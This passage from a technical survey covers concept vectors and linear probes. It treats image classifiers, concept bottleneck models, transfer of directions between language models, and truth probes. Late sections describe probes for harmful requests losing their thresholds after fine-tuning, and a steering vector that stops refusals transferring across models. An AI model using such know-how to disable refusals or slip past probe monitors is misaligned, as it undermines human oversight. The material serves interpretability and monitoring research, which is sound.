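Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variances of the noise and how it varies together. In this example,

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

w = (1/0.36) × (1, −0.8) ≈ (2.8, −2.2)

The second neuron gets a large negative weight because it helps cancel the noise in the first. When noise raises the first neuron, it usually raises the second as well. Subtracting 0.8 times the second neuron reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6, while the concept's effect stays at 1. With a threshold halfway between the groups, this raises accuracy from 69% to 80%, but it also turns the classifier's direction 39 degrees away from the direction in which the concept moves activations.

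This can produce a wrong TCAV score. Suppose a class's output depends only on the second neuron. The concept has no effect on this output, and a step along (1, 0) correctly leaves it unchanged. But a step along the classifier's direction lowers the second neuron's activation, which lowers the output for every picture. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which wrongly implies that the concept always lowers the class's output.

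Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on concepts they could add to pictures themselves. They put timestamps on pictures of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. The true direction is the change in a picture's activation when the concept is added. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, although the support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

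They also used the vectors to correct networks that had learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They retrained the networks with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to changes along the vector. Before this correction, VGG16 classified 28% of pictures with timestamps correctly. Accuracy rose to between 30% and 37% with vectors from four kinds of linear classifier, and to 69% with the difference of means. In a vision transformer, however, the best classifier vector gave 72% and the difference of means 73%.

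### How different the two vectors are in practice

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found much less difference between the two methods. With 10 training examples, the vectors were nearly identical. With 50, they clearly differed, but their maximised pictures usually still looked the same. A likely reason is that a classifier has to learn from examples which neurons' noise varies together. The two-neuron calculation assumes this is known exactly, which is unrealistic with 10 pictures and 100,000 neurons.

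The methods do differ on other data. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies a network that recognises individual animals. Two types of linear classifier gave nearly the same direction, but finding the concepts, such as age, required a trained boundary because the line between the two class averages was not enough.

The difference of means has its own weakness, because it includes everything that tends to accompany the concept. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) used photographs of celebrities to compute vectors for 39 attributes in DINOv2, a large image network. They then removed each vector from the activations of faces that lacked the attribute, which should not have affected a classifier that predicts whether the person is male. Removing the difference of means lowered the classifier's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points on average, while removing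 the support vector machine's direction lowered it by 0.02. For example, the average face with a beard differs from the average face without one in many ways that distinguish men from women.

The difference of means did better than the support vector machine on watermarks that the researchers' dataset adds to ordinary photographs. In two tests on another network, removing the difference-of-means vector left 11% and 19% of the accuracy loss caused by the watermark, compared with 39% and 69% for the support vector machine's vector. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that a vector's accuracy at detecting its concept did not predict how well removing the vector worked.

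These results are fairly consistent. A watermark or timestamp can appear on any picture, so few other features differ between the two averages. The difference of means is therefore close to the concept's true effect. Beards occur with many other features, and a classifier can ignore those that don't help separate the groups.

### Masks, pooling and localisation maps

To make vectors represent the object and not its surroundings, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the position of each number in the activation. The layer produces a stack of small grids, and each cell corresponds to an area of the picture. The contribution of position p to the probe's output is

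φ(p) = v₁(p)h₁(p) + v₂(p)h₂(p) + …

with one term for each grid.

One remedy is to train the vector on segmentation masks, which mark the area the object covers, instead of on one label per picture. The vector must make φ(p) high inside the mask and low outside it, so a response to the road beside a car now counts as an error. The researchers also tried combining this method with the ordinary classifier, either by averaging the two vectors or by training a single vector on both tasks.

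Another remedy is pooling, which sums each grid before training so that a feature has the same weight wherever it appears. This prevents the kind of position dependence that Nicolson and colleagues found in the melanoma classifier and greatly reduces the number of weights.

The same formula produces a localisation map, which shows where in a picture the probe's output comes from. Each position includes an equal share of b, so the map sums to the probe's logit. For cars, the maps showed that ordinary probes often responded to wheels and road, while mask-trained probes responded to surfaces such as shiny metal.

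For buildings, the ordinary probe often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. This was hard to see in maximised pictures. Pooling made this reliance much less common. The maps reveal such a problem but do not correct it.

### Three measures of concept alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three classes of measure to supplement ordinary accuracy.

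*Hard accuracy* is a probe's accuracy on test pictures after the background of each is replaced with a random picture that lacks the concept. A horse probe that relies on pasture should have low hard accuracy.

The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's output that fall inside the object's mask. If an object covers a tenth of a picture, contributions spread evenly over it would score 0.1, so the score is meaningful only relative to the size of the objects.

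*Augmentation robustness* measures how little the probe's output changes when the picture changes but the concept doesn't, for example when the picture is flipped. If Δh is the resulting change in the activation and v has length 1, the score is

R = 1 − average of |v·Δh| / ‖Δh‖

It is 1 if the change is always perpendicular to the vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested flipping, removing colour, adding noise and replacing the background. These are their results with 50 training pictures of each kind, averaged over five repetitions, with robustness shown for new backgrounds:

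| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Average of classifier and masks | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Trained on both tasks | 81.5% | 54.4% | 0.147 | 0.961 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
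| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Masks, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Average, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |
| Trained on both tasks, pooled | 82.1% | 54.7% | 0.152 | 0.956 |

Pooling improved both ordinary and hard accuracy for every method. Masks gave the highest hard accuracy and segmentation scores but the lowest ordinary accuracy. Averaging the classifier and mask vectors, with pooling, seems the best compromise, but it requires masks, which few datasets have.

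Hard accuracy was low for every method. Even the best vector was right only 60.7% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. Some of the drop may come from the test, because an object pasted onto a random background looks unlike a normal photograph and may produce unusual activations. But without pooling, the mask-trained vectors lost only 4 points, compared with 28 for the ordinary classifier, so dependence on the background probably explains much of the difference.

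A high robustness score is useful evidence only for a vector that also detects its concept. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change, so a random vector would score about 0.997, higher than every vector in the table.

More training pictures helped the classifier and mask vectors but did not make the difference of means more accurate. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the average. A classifier can adjust its boundary to include that horse, so unusual examples are particularly valuable for training it.

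### Removing unwanted components

If a false-positive vector represents what accompanies the concept, subtracting it might leave the concept itself. With both vectors scaled to length 1, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed

v_new = v − (v·f)f

where v is the ordinary vector and f the false-positive vector. The result is perpendicular to f. For cars, the maximised picture then contained much less road and vegetation, and most other concepts they tried also gave clearer pictures. But they show this only in pictures and do not report accuracy or alignment scores for the new vectors. The subtraction may also remove part of the concept, since a false positive for "dog" can share fur and legs with a real dog. They note that adding the false positives to the training data as examples without the concept might work better.

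A researcher who has labels for several correlated concepts can separate their vectors from one another. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for attributes such as "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in photographs of celebrities. They started from differences of means and adjusted all the vectors together to minimise

L_concepts + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

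The first term measures how well the vectors fit their concepts. C is a table with one vector per row, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty adds up the squared differences between CCᵀ and I, the table CCᵀ would equal if all the vectors were perpendicular. For two vectors with a similarity of 0.6, the penalty is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. α sets the penalty's strength, and if it is too high, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer represent their concepts.

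With a suitable α, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and on average detected their concepts about as well as before, though detection of "pale skin" improved and detection of "young" got worse. Adding the original necktie vector to an image generator's activations gave people moustaches and glasses as well as ties. The adjusted vector added the tie and changed the face much less.

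Erogullari and colleagues then trained a network to recognise blond hair using pictures where blond hair often appeared with a timestamp, and the timestamp often appeared with a white box. Removing the original timestamp vector slightly improved accuracy on pictures with timestamps but substantially reduced it on clean ones. Removing the adjusted vector instead gave good accuracy on both.

These improvements are useful for steering, but perpendicular vectors do not necessarily describe the network more accurately, because it may encode related concepts in similar directions. Measuring how well each vector detects its concept in the original photographs does not show whether perpendicular vectors are more accurate, because beards and neckties are still correlated in those photographs.

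### Evidence that the vectors capture something

ResNet-50 distinguishes more than a hundred dog breeds, so a small step along a "dog" direction should raise its outputs for breeds more often than for other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this by computing TCAV scores for all 1,000 classes on pictures of dogs. The step raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time, while scores for most other classes were near the 50% expected if the concept is irrelevant. All the methods showed this pattern.

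Classes for correlated concepts, such as primates, also had raised scores, but pooling reduced them. In several late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out. The researchers attribute this to poor alignment, since earlier work had found that concepts usually become easier to detect in later layers.

The 70% is good evidence that the vectors have some connection to the network's representation of dogs. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the animal, because a network may also use a lawn or a sofa as a sign of a dog. Running the same test with the false-positive vector would help separate the animal's effect from that of its surroundings.

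### Control tasks and the main reply to them

Language researchers raised an earlier version of this worry, that a probe may learn the task itself rather than find the information in the network. Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to address it. Comparing layers by selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, can change which one looks best. In ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer than the second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only reflect that the word is easier to identify from that layer.

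Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reply that researchers should always use the most accurate probe, however complex. They define the aim of probing as measuring the information that an activation R contains about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's prediction error gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits, and a probe on the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23. The activations therefore contain at least about 3.4 bits of information about the label. On this view, it is a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the network encodes the structure or the probe learned it.

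They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although knowing a language involves memorising words. They add that the random labels are unrealistically simple, since each word always has the same label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb.

Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their own definition. If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they leave the definition of "easily" to others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring it by how briefly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which accounts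 for both the probe's accuracy and the effort it needs.

The reply gives no reason to prefer a complex probe for concept vectors. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information about whether it shows a horse. Researchers want to know whether the network represents horses along a direction, and only a linear probe provides such a direction.

But random labels would not expose a false-positive probe, because its accuracy on them would fall to chance, like that of the probe that detected daylight instead of stripes. Selectivity would then be about 24 points for the false-positive probes and 31 for the ordinary ones, and both kinds would appear to detect something real.

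A control can work better if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when inserted into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, so they had detected more than position. A similar control for a horse probe would shuffle labels only among photographs of similar pastures, which requires enough photographs both with and without horses.

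## Explaining a trained network without retraining it

Training a large network costs more than most researchers can afford, so much of the appeal of concept vectors is that they work on networks somebody else has already trained. Kim and colleagues made this a selling point of TCAV. Researchers often say that such a method "transfers" to a new network, which can mean three different things:

| Meaning | Data | Computation | Access |
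|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the method to a frozen network | Labelled examples of the concept | One forward pass per example and a small fit | The network's activations |
| Training a new probe on another network | The same labelled examples | The same again | The other network's activations |
| Moving the direction itself to another network | Unlabelled inputs, usually thousands or more | One forward pass per input through both networks, and a linear regression | Both networks' activations |

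Moving a concept direction from one network to another saves labels but usually not computation. Training a new probe on a few hundred labelled examples takes less computation than fitting a map between the two networks. A map is worth fitting when there are many directions to move or when labelled examples are hard to get.

### Training the concepts into the network

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained networks to use named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone.

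Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on ordinary networks to see whether the probes could recover the same concepts. In one comparison, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, versus 0.84 for the bottleneck models. They add that even an accurate probe does not show how to change the activations so that only the probed concept changes.

Concept bottleneck models need concept labels for every training image, which is why Storås and Sundgaard's model performed badly with six retinal abnormalities. Bottleneck models are also often less accurate than unrestricted networks.

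### Replacing only the last layer

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the bottleneck from a network that is already trained. They freeze it and take h, its last activation before the output. For each concept, they train a support vector machine on 50 pairs of images to get a concept vector c, then compute

score = (h·c) / ‖c‖²

A new linear layer predicts the class from these scores alone. A penalty pushes many of the layer's weights to zero, so a person can see which concepts count towards each class. As with TCAV, the concept images don't have to come from the network's training data.

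The experiments used 170 concepts for everyday objects, 112 for birds and 8 for moles. The results for pictures of single objects and for birds are accuracies. For objects in scenes, the measure is mean average precision, which is high when pictures with an object rank above those without it. For moles, it is the AUC, the probability that a random malignant mole scores higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

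| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Objects in scenes (COCO-Stuff) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Moles (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Moles from another collection (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

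Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the concept-only version comparable to the original everywhere except on CIFAR-100. This seems generous, since the concept-only version also lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.085 on the second mole dataset. Still, 0.947 is a strong result for a classifier that uses only eight numbers.

High accuracy does not prove that the original network used these concepts, because the final layer is new. With 170 scores, even random directions would preserve much of the information in the activation.

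The last column adds a residual part, a second linear layer r that receives the whole activation:

output = g(scores) + r(h)

Here g is the concept layer, which stays fixed while the residual part, r, is trained to correct its errors. On CIFAR-100, the residual part raised accuracy by 16 points, a gain that no concept explains. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mostly changed predictions that were wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which the residual part maintains performance but makes the explanation less faithful.

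### Editing a concept

The doctor who wanted Kim and colleagues' network to put less emphasis on aneurysms had no way to make that change, but in a post-hoc bottleneck model she could have made it by lowering one weight.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits in ten situations where a misleading concept accompanied a class during training. In one, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. Setting the misleading concept's weight for the class to zero raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate raised it to 75.0%. Training the last layer on pictures from the test setting gave 85.9%, so the edit achieved almost half of that gain without new pictures. When the model included the residual part, the same edit raised accuracy only from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because the residual part still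 contained information about the misleading concept.

In practice, people may not know which concept is misleading. Thirty volunteers, mostly machine learning practitioners and researchers, therefore looked at the ten concepts with the highest weights for a class and removed those that made no sense to them. They took 34 seconds per model on average and raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy to 60.4%.

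### Masking the input of a copied chess network

Hammersborg and Strümke wanted a stronger guarantee for their information-importance maps, which mark the pieces a chess network uses. They put a second network, the masker, in front of the chess network. For each type of piece on each square, the masker outputs a probability P of letting that information through. During training, a random draw with these probabilities determines what passes, and a penalty on their sum trains the masker to hide as much as possible. The chess network cannot directly read anything the masker removes.

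This method doesn't work on a frozen network because the two networks must learn together. Hammersborg and Strümke instead trained a new network, with a masker, to reproduce the move probabilities of a trained one. This should need fewer games than learning from human moves, because each position provides a probability for every move instead of one example move. But the guarantee then applies only to the copy, and many combinations of network and masker were unstable during training.

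The maps also need careful reading because they may understate a piece's importance. In a puzzle with checkmate in one move, the king that had to be mated received low importance, but its importance rose when Hammersborg and Strümke moved it to a less usual square. They suspect that the network had inferred the king's usual position from the other pieces. If so, a piece can still influence the move when it is hidden. They concede that the masker may obscure information rather than remove it.

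### Concept vectors from text descriptions

Concept vectors can come from text as well as from labelled images. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. The text network's vector for "stripes" can therefore serve as a concept vector for the image network.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this for concepts from ConceptNet, an open database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Without the residual part, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.0% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100. Some of the gain may come from using more concepts: 206 for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100, instead of 170. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil of some moles.

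This works directly only for CLIP's own image network. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, extended it to other image networks. They ran the same ImageNet pictures through a network and through CLIP, then used linear regression to find a matrix A and a vector b such that Ah + b is close to CLIP's vector for each picture. If t is the text vector for a concept, the match between text and picture depends on

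t·(Ah + b) = (Aᵀt)·h + t·b

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The last term is the same for every picture, so the text has become a linear probe on the original network, with weight vector Aᵀt. (Moayeri and colleagues also divide by the lengths of the vectors.) If CLIP's vector for "car" partly reflects roads, so will the probe.

The networks had learned only from ImageNet, without text, but some still reached 85% accuracy at sorting pictures into 17 broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, by comparing them with text vectors. Most recognised colours better than CLIP did, but most were barely above chance on digits, probably because digits matter little for recognising ImageNet's objects. Mapping from CLIP into other networks was less accurate. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP's vectors containing fewer numbers, since predicting many numbers from few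 is harder.

They also built a bottleneck model with 28 attributes without using concept labels. It classified 93.8% of pictures correctly, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true attributes. But its scores detected the attributes with an AUC of only 0.8, so the scores probably also contained other information about the classes. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also automates the choice of concepts by extracting them from a network's activations and having a multimodal language model name them.

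### Carrying directions between language models

Language models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, so moving a direction between them also requires a map. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between models from the same family. On eight classification tasks, they applied a probe trained on a 70-million-parameter model to mapped activations from a 160-million-parameter model, and it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model.

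Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors, which change the language of a response, between Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, and for others it hardly worked. The vectors tended to work better for more common languages.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fit a map between the same two sizes of Gemma 2 using ten million tokens of text. A vector that stops the smaller model from refusing harmful requests had a similar effect on the larger one, although they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. They note that concurrent work reported mixed or negative results with linear maps. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead fits the map to the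 vectors each model uses to convert activations into token scores. Most steering vectors transferred from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models had similar effects on the 8-billion-parameter model.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred truthfulness and sentiment directions between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used maps between the models' activations, fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. To use model A's probe on model B, one maps B's activations to A's and applies the probe there, which gives a linear probe on B. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it goes through a separate map from A to B.

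The moved probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. If the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, which is 0.47 above chance, a moved probe that keeps 85% of that margin has an AUC of 0.90. The moved steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, less than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

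Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, transferred a direction across a much larger size gap, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to models with up to 235 billion. The direction makes a model check its own reasoning less. With its strength tuned separately for each model, it reduced token use by 30–35% on 400 mathematics questions. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every size. The original small model also lost accuracy, so the transfer alone cannot explain the loss.

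### Probes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data but usually keeps the size and layout of its layers, so a probe trained on the original model can run on the fine-tuned one without a map between their activations. Anyone who uses the probe to monitor a regularly updated model needs to know whether it still works.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used 450 prompts to train probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model: a chat model and a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The AUC was 0.88–0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

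The difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet on the reasoning models the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a new probe achieved. In each case, this was more than the angle predicted. If both groups formed round clouds and only the rotation mattered, a 30-degree turn would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. One likely reason for the difference is that activations can move perpendicular to a probe's weight vector without changing its output. The angle is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

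The old threshold can fail even when the AUC is stable. The probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

Where the probe reads the activation also matters. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, applied frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The fine-tuning data were harmless, but 84 versions complied with substantially more harmful requests than the original models did. At the last token of the request, the frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, with an AUC of at least 0.9987.

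At the last token before the answer, the probes kept a median of only 38% of their original separation in those 84 versions, and at the old threshold they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. They still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUC of at least 0.981, so a new threshold would fix most of the problem. A probe for request length also lost separation at this token, so fine-tuning affects more than harmfulness there. But the harmfulness probe's loss of separation tracked the loss of refusals much more closely than the length probe's did.

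*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern for information about who wrote a text. When probes were moved between base models and their fine-tuned versions, their performance changed little on activations at the text itself, but they worked only partly on activations where the model forms its answer.

### Models with closed activations

These methods don't help an outsider who can only send a model inputs and read its answers, because fitting and running a probe both require activations. For AlphaZero, other researchers had to wait for an open substitute, Leela Chess Zero. Transferring a direction from an open model also requires access to the closed one, since fitting the usual map requires activations from both models and using the direction requires access to the closed model's internals. An outsider could train an open copy on the closed model's answers, much as Hammersborg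 and Strümke copied a chess network, but a probe on the copy would show only what the copy encodes, and the original might produce the same answers differently.

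## Truth directions in language models

A language model can output a false statement because its training data contained the error. It can also do so because the prompt tells it to lie, for example, even though its activations still contain the right answer. If models encode truth as a direction, a probe could tell the two cases apart. The evidence for such a direction is fairly good for simple facts and much weaker for deception.

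### Where the probe reads

A language model computes a separate activation for every token at each layer. It starts with a list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer adds its result to this list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never backwards, so in "The city of Toronto is in Canada", the activation at "Toronto" cannot depend on which country the sentence names. A researcher has to choose both a layer and a token to probe, and a probe for the truth of this sentence has to use the activation at "Canada" or a later token.

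Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, based this choice on an experiment with LLaMA-2, an open family of language models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Their prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They replaced one activation at a time with the activation at the same place in a prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the answer moved towards TRUE.

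Activations mattered at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The end of the statement is the natural place to look for a representation of its truth, because the model has processed the whole statement but has not yet selected an answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

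### Simple true and false statements

The datasets were designed to contain statements that the models would almost certainly classify correctly, so that a probe's failure would not simply reflect a model's ignorance. The statements in each basic dataset followed one template, such as one for the location of a city, the meaning of a Spanish word or which of two numbers is larger. Other datasets contained negations of the statements about cities and Spanish words, or pairs of statements about cities joined with "and" or "or".

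Their main probe was the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, and they also trained probes by logistic regression. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have detected something fairly general.

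Probes transferred less well in the smallest model. When Marks and Tegmark plotted its activations for statements comparing numbers, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models encode more abstract concepts, although three models from one family are a small sample.

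A simple model explains how two truth directions can point in opposite directions. Suppose an activation contains a direction v for truth and another direction u for how closely the words are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are:

h = t·v + a·u

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is 1 for closely associated words and −1 for others. In ordinary statements about cities, a equals t, so the difference of means is 2(v + u). In negated statements, a equals −t, so the difference of means is 2(v − u). For example, "Paris is not in France" is false although its words are closely associated. In a dataset with equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, the association cancels out and the difference of means is 2v.

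If u and v are perpendicular and u is much longer, the directions for ordinary and negated statements are almost opposite. If u and v are equally long, the directions are perpendicular, and if v is much longer, they are almost the same. Marks and Tegmark found all three patterns in the 13-billion-parameter model, in this order from early to late layers. Adding negated statements to the training data also improved transfer, mainly to other negated statements.

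### Making a model treat false statements as true

To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations at the end of false statements about Spanish words. They scaled it so that, according to the probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They then recorded D, the probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE, and computed

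effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, and the change raises it from −0.5 to 0.3, the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as confidently true as it does genuine true ones. In the reverse experiment, they subtracted the direction from true statements. These are the results for four of their five training sets:

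| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
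| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The training data contained no Spanish vocabulary statements, so the first six rows are strong evidence that the model's answers depend on a direction shared across topics. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means had a much larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that a classifier's weights tilt away from the concept to cancel noise. Most of that advantage disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

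### Truth or likely text

Language models learn by predicting text, so a probe trained on true and false statements might only detect how probable the text is. For statements about Spanish words, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the text's log probability under the 70-billion-parameter model. The correlation was negative for negated statements, at −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the statement false.

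Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes to distinguish text ending in the most likely token from text ending in the 100th most likely, using text that made no factual claim. These probes classified the Spanish statements well but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so a truth probe that works on both ordinary and negated statements must detect more than probability.

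The interventions are less conclusive. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from likely and unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, larger than those of the direction from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish statements, and they tested the interventions only on those. Negated statements would have been a better test, because the two explanations predict opposite changes for them.

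### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

A few months earlier, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had tested existing truth probes on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. These probes had hidden layers, so they were not linear. After training on six other topics, they correctly classified 81–83% of science statements but only 37–41% of negated science statements. Adding the non-negated science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 53–60%.

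They also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. But a probe that outputs 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it satisfies both conditions perfectly. At the last layer, the trained probe did almost exactly this, with an average output of 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. Its accuracy was 55%.

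Marks and Tegmark's results are a partial reply, since their probes did generalize to negated statements in larger models. It is unclear why Marks and Tegmark succeeded when adding negations had helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They used simpler statements, linear probes and earlier layers, any of which could be the reason.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a probe could be accurate by detecting a property other than truth. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all such statements are also widely believed, easy to verify and socially acceptable to assert. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, one dataset labels the statement that humans have five senses as true. Consistency does not solve the problem either, because the probabilities of "true and widely believed" and its negation also add up to 1.

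Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Popular misconceptions would be a natural way to test the difference, but only if the model encodes the correct answer. A researcher would need evidence of this from something other than the probe.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that an accurate probe need not reveal what a model "believes". If your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, you can predict prices by reversing them, but your predictions are not his beliefs. They adopt three conditions from Harding (2023) for when an activation pattern represents a property: it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide evidence about the second condition, which a probe's accuracy cannot test.

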